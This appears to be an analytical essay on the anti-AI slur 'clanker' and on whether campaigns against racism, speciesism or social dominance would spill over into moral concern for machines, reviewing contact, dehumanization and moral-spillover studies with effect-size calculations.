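The NPR story *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (Michigan Public, 2025) describes several of the popular "clanker" videos. In one, a man and a woman drive past a delivery robot stranded on grass, call it "filthy" and shout "Clanker!" In another, with more than 7.7 million views, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 whose daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend. He coughs "clanker" and "garbage" into his fist and orders the robot to stay away from her. Other people filmed mock apologies to their future robot overlords for using the word.

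All three views of AI appear in this material. The delivery robot is a lowly worker, the boyfriend threatens a family's customs, and the overlords have taken power. The linguist Adam Aleksic told NPR that the word met a social need as AI took people's jobs and replaced online creators, which suggests that people see AI as a rival. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, used the word to promote a bill that would let callers reach a human instead of an automated phone system, but his complaint was about how companies treat customers.

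Many of the skits borrowed their scenes from the history of American racism. *"Clanker" stems from growing fatigue with AI technology*, an article in the school newspaper The Harker Aquila, describes a video by the influencer Stanzi Potenza, who plays a waitress belittling a robot in a restaurant styled after the 1950s South. Some commenters objected that the video mirrored racism against Black people and turned real suffering into content. Prospect wrote that clanker videos had the format and tone of racist, homophobic and misogynist memes.

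Salon (2025) quotes similar objections to a drawing, supposedly by a child, of a droid surrounded by insults such as "tin skin" and "oil slurper". One user called the meme an excuse for white people "to almost say slurs with plausible deniability." On this view, the robot stands in for a racial group, and the pleasure comes from breaking a taboo about race.

Defenders reply that racism is something people do to other people, and that nobody oppresses computer chips. Some want a word that reminds users they aren't talking to a person. Rolling Stone India reports another defense, that people find it more acceptable to mock those above them than those below. That defense works only if AI is on the side of the powerful, so it suits a joke about a technology company's chatbot better than one about a robot kept out of a restaurant.

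Aleksic points out the irony that people who use a slur for machines "bring them up to the level of humans" in order to put them down, because a slur needs a target with some personality. Mütt (2026) considers a different reading in *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*, a master's thesis on arguments about such words in news articles and on Reddit. If companies talk about AI as though it were a person, calling it a clanker can be a way of refusing to do the same, because the word makes it sound mechanical and ridiculous. Someone who uses the word this way is expressing the factual belief that the machine has no mind, whereas someone who acts out a scene of segregation is imagining a machine that has one.

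Mütt notes that "clanker" isn't a slur by the usual academic definition, because it doesn't target a historically subordinated group of people. Many Reddit users agreed, but others treated it as a slur, some because they thought the people who used it also used other slurs.

That last suspicion is a claim about a correlation, and no study seems to have tested it. Mütt examined how people argue about the word and didn't measure anyone's racial prejudice. View counts can't settle the question either, since some people may laugh at the robot-boyfriend video because it makes a bigoted father look ridiculous, and others because they enjoy the insults.

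A useful survey would measure racism, social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), then ask separately about using the insult for a chatbot and about enjoying skits with and without racial references. If racism predicted only enjoyment of the skits with racial references, it would be linked to jokes about race rather than to contempt for machines. If it also predicted insulting a chatbot, that would give the shared-prejudice view some support, but the survey would still need to ask whether respondents think it is possible to wrong a machine.

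Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from November 12, 2026. The company says the rule is for extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, so a single insult would presumably not break it. People may judge the rule by how they see AI. Someone who thinks a chatbot might have feelings may see the rule as protecting a possible victim, while someone who sees AI as an instrument of rich companies may think it protects a product from its customers.

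## Whether reducing one prejudice would help machines

Anthis and Paez advise starting with beings now at the edge of the moral circle. This will help machines only if changing one attitude also changes others, and correlations alone can't establish that it does.

No experiment seems to have tested whether reducing prejudice against people or animals also reduces prejudice against machines. Changing one attitude sometimes changes another, but the effects are often small or hard to reproduce, and attitudes seem to spread most easily between similar groups. Judging by the correlations measured so far, even a successful campaign against hierarchy would change attitudes to machines very little.

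### When contact with one group improves attitudes to another

People who get to know members of another group tend to become less prejudiced against that group. Contact with one group can also improve attitudes toward other groups, which the American psychologist Thomas Pettigrew called the "secondary transfer effect". For example, someone who makes a friend from Turkey might become warmer toward refugees from Syria.

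Pettigrew (2009), in *Secondary Transfer Effect of Contact*, followed representative samples of Germans over time. Contact with one group also reduced prejudice against other groups, but only those similar to the first in stereotypes, status or stigma. Pettigrew warns that prejudiced people avoid contact, so this effect looks larger than it is unless researchers allow for earlier prejudice.

*Generalized Prejudice Reduction* (Pajovic and Rodrigues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people who imagined meeting an illegal immigrant became less prejudiced against legal immigrants, political refugees and Black people. Their attitudes to women did not change significantly.

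Psychologists have proposed two main ways that contact with one group could reduce prejudice against others. Liking for that group may spread to groups that resemble it, or the contact may lead people to stop treating their own group as the standard for everyone else. *Secondary Transfer Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Tausch and colleagues, 2010) examined both in surveys of 1,653 people in Cyprus, 1,973 in Northern Ireland and 275 in Texas, and in a study that followed 411 people in Northern Ireland over time.

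Whether machines would benefit depends on how a reduction in prejudice spreads. Liking that spreads by resemblance might reach a humanoid robot but probably not a program on a server. Doubts about one's own group could in principle extend further, but someone who no longer judges all people by German standards may still judge everything else by human ones.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for the effect is, even among humans. In *On the Generalization of Intergroup Contact*, Meleady and colleagues (2019) call the effect well established. In *A longitudinal test of secondary transfer effects of negative intergroup contact*, Kauff, Kotzur and colleagues (2023) used studies that followed people over time, which separate cause from effect better than single surveys do. They found no robust evidence that the effects of good or bad contact spread to other groups.

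The secondary transfer effect has also had little study. *A Review on the Secondary Transfer Effect of Intergroup Contact* (Ünver, Çakal and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 14 of the 515 studies in the best-known meta-analysis of contact examined it. In March 2026, a notice from EASP, a European association of social psychologists, still requested unpublished results (*Meta-analysis on the Secondary Transfer Effect (STE)*, 2026). Some of the experiments are tiny. *The Secondary Transfer Effect of Intergroup Contact* divided 58 White South African students among three conditions, about 19 in each. An experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which are rare in research on prejudice.

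### Comparing animals to humans

Even if prejudices against different human groups are hard to change together, the interspecies model of prejudice implies that improving attitudes to animals can improve attitudes to people. If people thought more highly of animals, comparing a minority to animals would do less damage.

Costello and Hodson (2010), in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, tested this by having Canadian students read editorials. Some editorials stressed that animals are like humans, some that humans are like animals, and others stressed the divide between the two. Students who read that animals are like humans, even highly prejudiced ones, credited immigrants with more of the qualities people regard as uniquely human. Students who humanized immigrants more also felt more empathy for them and were more inclined to see immigrants and Canadians as one group, and both responses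 predicted less prejudice.

Saying that humans are like animals had no such benefit, although it describes the same resemblance. Saying that animals are like humans raises animals toward human status, while the reverse comparison may lower humans.

*Re-huminization*, Costello's master's thesis, probably describes the same experiment, with a neutral control group. People who read that animals are like humans were less prejudiced against both animals and immigrants. If the data are the same, the thesis adds detail but doesn't count as a replication.

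Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, followed with three studies. In the first, 36 Australian students spent ten minutes writing about how humans and animals are similar, then marked which of 26 animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for. Those who wrote that animals are like humans marked 20.4 animals on average, and those who wrote that humans are like animals marked 14.1. But the students chose the direction of the comparison themselves, and those who already cared about animals may have chosen differently.

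The second study avoided that problem by assigning editorials to 51 students. Those who read that animals are like humans again had wider circles (15.0 animals against 10.1). The result is fragile, because Bastian and colleagues dropped two students from the other group for marking more than 23 animals, far above that group's average. If those two marked 25 each, including them narrows the gap to about 3.7 animals and raises the p-value from .019 to about .08. The editorials also differed in content. One described animals as making choices and understanding abstract ideas, while the other focused on human hunger and lust.

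The third study is the most informative because it added a control group and measured concern for people. The researchers asked 109 Canadian students to write on one of three questions: what makes animals similar to humans, what makes humans similar to animals, or what makes telephones similar to computers. The students then rated how likely they would be to take a stand if someone treated Black people, Asians, Muslims, Aboriginal people or immigrants unfairly. When analyzing these ratings, the researchers left out 19 students who belonged to one of these groups.

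| Essay | Animals in the moral circle | Speciesism (1 to 5) | Concern for human outgroups (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals are like humans | 14.6 | 2.15 | 82.8 |
| Humans are like animals | 10.7 | 2.61 | 71.4 |
| Telephones are like computers | 10.9 | 2.54 | 77.0 |

The essay comparing animals to humans clearly improved attitudes to animals compared with both other essays. The evidence that it increased concern for human outgroups is much weaker. That concern was 11 points higher than after the reverse essay, but only 6 points higher than after the essay on telephones. The 6-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = .188), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14.

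*An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations* (Hodson and Dhont, 2023) cites this study by Bastian and colleagues as showing an effect of 0.66 standard deviations on concern for marginalized people. That figure compares the two essays about animals. A campaigner needs the comparison with the control group, which gives an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations. Confirming an effect of that size would take around 120 people per group, and the study had about 30.

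No direct replication of the 2010 or 2012 experiments seems to have been published. Hodson and Dhont report a related attempt in which a video on the similarities between humans and animals narrowed the divide that children perceived between them, but did not affect dehumanization or racial prejudice. They suggest that children may need something stronger and more concrete. *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* also found no such benefit. It suggests that subtle dehumanization, such as denying people complex emotions, may respond to different methods than blatant dehumanization, such as openly comparing people to animals.

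### An experiment on three prejudices at once

Pajovic and Rodrigues came closest to testing the shared-prejudice view for prejudices against living beings. They assigned each of 201 White American men to read about and imagine an encounter with a Black man, a woman, a cow or, as a control, a neglected building. The texts invited empathy, and the men also wrote what they would do next. They then answered questionnaires on social dominance orientation (SDO), racism, sexism and speciesism. If SDO underlies all three prejudices, imagining the cow should have reduced racism as well as speciesism.

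None of the texts significantly reduced the prejudice it targeted, so the study couldn't test whether such a reduction would also improve attitudes toward machines. The text about the encounter with the Black man came closest, lowering racism by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale (p = .14). Social dominance orientation (SDO) didn't fall significantly in any group.

This is weak evidence against spillover. The men spent less than a minute on the text, and with about 50 in each group, the experiment would have missed a true drop in SDO of 0.3 standard deviations about seven times in ten. The failure does show how hard it is to produce the initial change that a spillover strategy needs. Lowe (2025), in *Has intergroup contact delivered*, makes a similar complaint about prejudice research in general, citing a review of 418 experiments that found mostly light-touch interventions and signs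 of publication bias.

### Why feeling may be the wrong bridge to machines

Reducing prejudice against animals might not reduce prejudice against machines, even if it reduced prejudice against other people. In the first two studies by Bastian and colleagues, people who compared animals to humans rated farm animals as more capable of sensations, including pain, hunger and pleasure, and this partly explained their wider moral circles. Their ratings of the animals' intellect did not differ significantly from those of other participants.

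Most people see machines as having more intellect than feeling, the opposite of how they see animals. A campaign that teaches people to care about pigs because pigs feel pain gives them no reason to care about a chatbot they believe feels nothing. It could even give them an argument for denying the chatbot moral concern.

The psychologist Nick Haslam's distinction between two kinds of dehumanization, which Hodson and Dhont describe, supports the same conclusion. Likening people to animals denies them the qualities that supposedly set humans apart from other species, while likening them to robots denies them qualities that humans share with animals but not with objects, such as warmth. A campaign that stresses what humans and animals have in common therefore also stresses what robots seem to lack.

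The effect could reverse if people came to believe that some machines feel. Someone who has learned to base moral concern on the capacity to suffer rather than on species would then have a reason to extend it to those machines. So animal advocacy might do little for machines now and more later, but only among people who accept the evidence that some machines feel.

### Moral spillover and AI

Manoli and Pauketat (2023), in *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, review what happens when people meet actual or imagined machines. They define moral spillover as the transfer of moral attitudes or behavior from one setting to another, which may mean from one being to another, from one action to a related one, or from the present to the future. Much of the research they cover concerns robots:

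| Starting point | What followed |
|---|---|
| Children aged 5 and 7 have a real dog at home | They treat a robot dog better |
| Friendly contact with one robot | More positive attitudes to robots in general |
| Contact with a robot, among people who already dislike robots | More negative attitudes to all robots |
| Interaction with an AI that seems highly autonomous | More negative attitudes to AIs in general |
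| Interaction with a robot that behaves generously | People give more to other humans |

Only the study of dogs looks at whether concern for a living being carries over to a machine. Its result is suggestive, but the children weren't randomly assigned to have dogs, and families that keep dogs may differ in other ways. The robot also looked like a dog, so the children may have treated it as they treat dogs. Manoli and Pauketat doubt that concern for a real dog would extend to a language model without a body.

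The other studies start with machines. They suggest that meeting one robot can improve attitudes to robots in general, including robots that look quite different, and that imagining a pleasant encounter is sometimes enough. Yet most measured attitudes or intentions, which often don't lead to action. Many were designed to improve users' experience rather than to study moral concern. As Manoli and Pauketat acknowledge, the studies were small and none had shown a lasting change in the moral consideration of AIs.

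Perspective-taking, or imagining a situation from another's point of view, is another candidate. Pajovic and Rodrigues cite a meta-analysis in which empathy and perspective-taking had the strongest effects on attitudes between human groups. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) explain in *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and AI* that it might work more widely because researchers have found many of the same psychological mechanisms in people's relations with animals and with AI. But to take a robot's perspective, a person first has to suppose that it has one, which many people doubt.

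A bad impression of one individual can also spread to others of its kind. *The AI Double Standard* (2025), by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, reports two experiments on how people react when an AI or a human acts immorally. In the first, with 720 participants, one assistant's bad behavior lowered moral concern for all assistants of its kind, by about the same amount whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 participants, the individual had a name, and people still held one AI's behavior against other AIs but no longer held one human's behavior against other humans.

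A scandal involving one company's chatbot could reduce concern for every other machine. This risk has little to do with racism or speciesism, and advocates who work on attitudes to AI cannot control how chatbots behave.

### Robots as a common outsider

The hope so far has been that concern spreads from people to machines, but people may also become more united by contrasting themselves with machines. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), by the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray, reports six studies with 3,312 participants in total.

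In the first study, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human outgroups. Jackson and colleagues then drew some participants' attention to the growing robot workforce. These participants expressed less prejudice and were more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives. In an economic simulation, they also paid their own group and other groups more equally. Differences of race and religion seem smaller when people are compared with robots, and the last two studies traced the effect to "panhumanism", a sense that all humans belong to one group.

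Costello and Hodson found something similar when their readers came to see immigrants and Canadians as "we". But their editorials had this effect by raising the status of animals, whereas the reminders about robots did so by drawing attention to something that isn't human. If human solidarity depends on a contrast with nonhumans, efforts to reduce racism and efforts to include machines could work against each other. A campaign with the message that we are all human would help immigrants, but it would do nothing for an AI or might make it seem more foreign.

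There are several reasons not to go that far. The outcomes were about how people treat other people, so they don't show that anyone became more willing to mistreat a robot. Being reminded of robot workers may also affect people differently from losing a job to one. Gamez-Djokic and a colleague found in 12 studies that resistance to automation was associated with antipathy toward immigrants, which conflicts with the first result of Jackson and colleagues. Both patterns could occur if robots unite people when they serve as a contrast to humans but divide them when people compete for the remaining jobs.

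The 2022 survey by Pauketat and Anthis also offers some evidence against a lasting trade-off between feeling part of humanity and including machines. If anything, people who identified with the whole world excluded AIs slightly less than others did. This suggests that people can feel close to all of humanity without needing to treat machines as outsiders, even if briefly comparing themselves with a robot strengthens that feeling.

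### What a campaign against hierarchy could achieve

Suppose a campaign lowers SDO by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 38th percentile. This would be an ambitious result. Pajovic and Rodrigues cite studies in which people had lower SDO after helping others, having contact with other groups or taking courses in social science, but their own texts did not lower it.

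Suppose also that SDO causes the whole of its correlations with speciesism (.42) and substratism (.16). Each attitude then falls by 0.3 times its correlation:

- speciesism: 0.3 × .42 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations
- substratism: 0.3 × .16 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

An average person would move to about the 45th percentile on speciesism, but only to the 48th on substratism. Correcting the .16 correlation for unreliable measures and a narrow sample raised it to about .27, which would make the drop in substratism 0.08 standard deviations. But if another cause, such as low empathy or politics, produces the correlation, lowering SDO might not change substratism at all.

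Few campaigns try to reduce SDO itself. For an antiracism campaign to reduce prejudice against machines through SDO, the drop in racism must lower SDO, and the drop in SDO must then lower prejudice against machines. The effect shrinks at each step. The table assumes that every campaign is equally successful with its own target and that causation runs in whichever direction favors the campaign. The .46 is the average correlation between SDO and ethnic prejudice.

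| What the campaign lowers by 0.3 standard deviations | Calculation | Fall in substratism |
|---|---|---|
| Substratism itself | – | 0.30 |
| SDO | 0.3 × .16 | 0.05 |
| Ethnic prejudice | 0.3 × .46 × .16 | 0.02 |
| Speciesism | 0.3 × .42 × .16 | 0.02 |

Animal campaigns could raise concern for robots somewhat more if they also worked in ways other than reducing SDO, such as increasing empathy. The 2022 survey implied a correlation of about .19 between concern for chimpanzees and concern for robots. Raising concern for chimpanzees by 0.3 standard deviations would then raise concern for robots by only about 0.06 standard deviations, even on the generous assumption that the correlation is entirely causal.

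Effects this small are very hard to confirm without large experiments. An experiment would need about 990 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall of 0.13 in speciesism, and about 6,800 in each to have the same chance of detecting the fall of 0.05 in substratism. An experiment with a few hundred participants could therefore find no spillover to machines even if every assumption in the calculation were true.

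### Broad campaigns or work on AI

Racism and factory farming harm people and animals now, so the calculation is not a reason against fighting them. A foundation that would fund this work anyway can treat any benefit to machines as a bonus. But on present evidence, funding it is a poor way to protect digital minds. A campaign focused on AI would need to lower substratism by only 0.05 standard deviations to match the broad campaign, which would have to change SDO by six times as much.

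Direct campaigns have not yet been shown to do much either. The video advocating for machine minds that De Freitas and colleagues tested had no clear effect on giving. Contact with robots can backfire among people who already dislike them, and so may appeals to guilt. Manoli and Pauketat note that in environmental research, making people feel guilty about one failure to act made them less likely to take up other green habits.

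They think it would be more effective to change core beliefs, for instance by encouraging people to see themselves as caring about all sentient beings. This self-image could lead people to care about both pigs and machines without depending on a change in SDO. But their evidence comes from other fields. In one study, people who saw exercise as part of who they are were better at acting on their intentions to exercise. Nobody has shown that a short campaign can give people such a self-image, or that it would last through the first serious conflict between human interests and a machine's.

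Animal advocacy could also help machines through the law, even if the public became no less speciesist. Anthis and Paez suggest that legal personhood for animals could lead to personhood for AIs. Hodson and Dhont note that many countries already grant personhood to corporations, but they expect many people to feel threatened when nonhuman beings gain this status, because human rights would no longer automatically come first. Granting personhood to chimpanzees might therefore set a useful precedent for machines while making the public more hostile to them.
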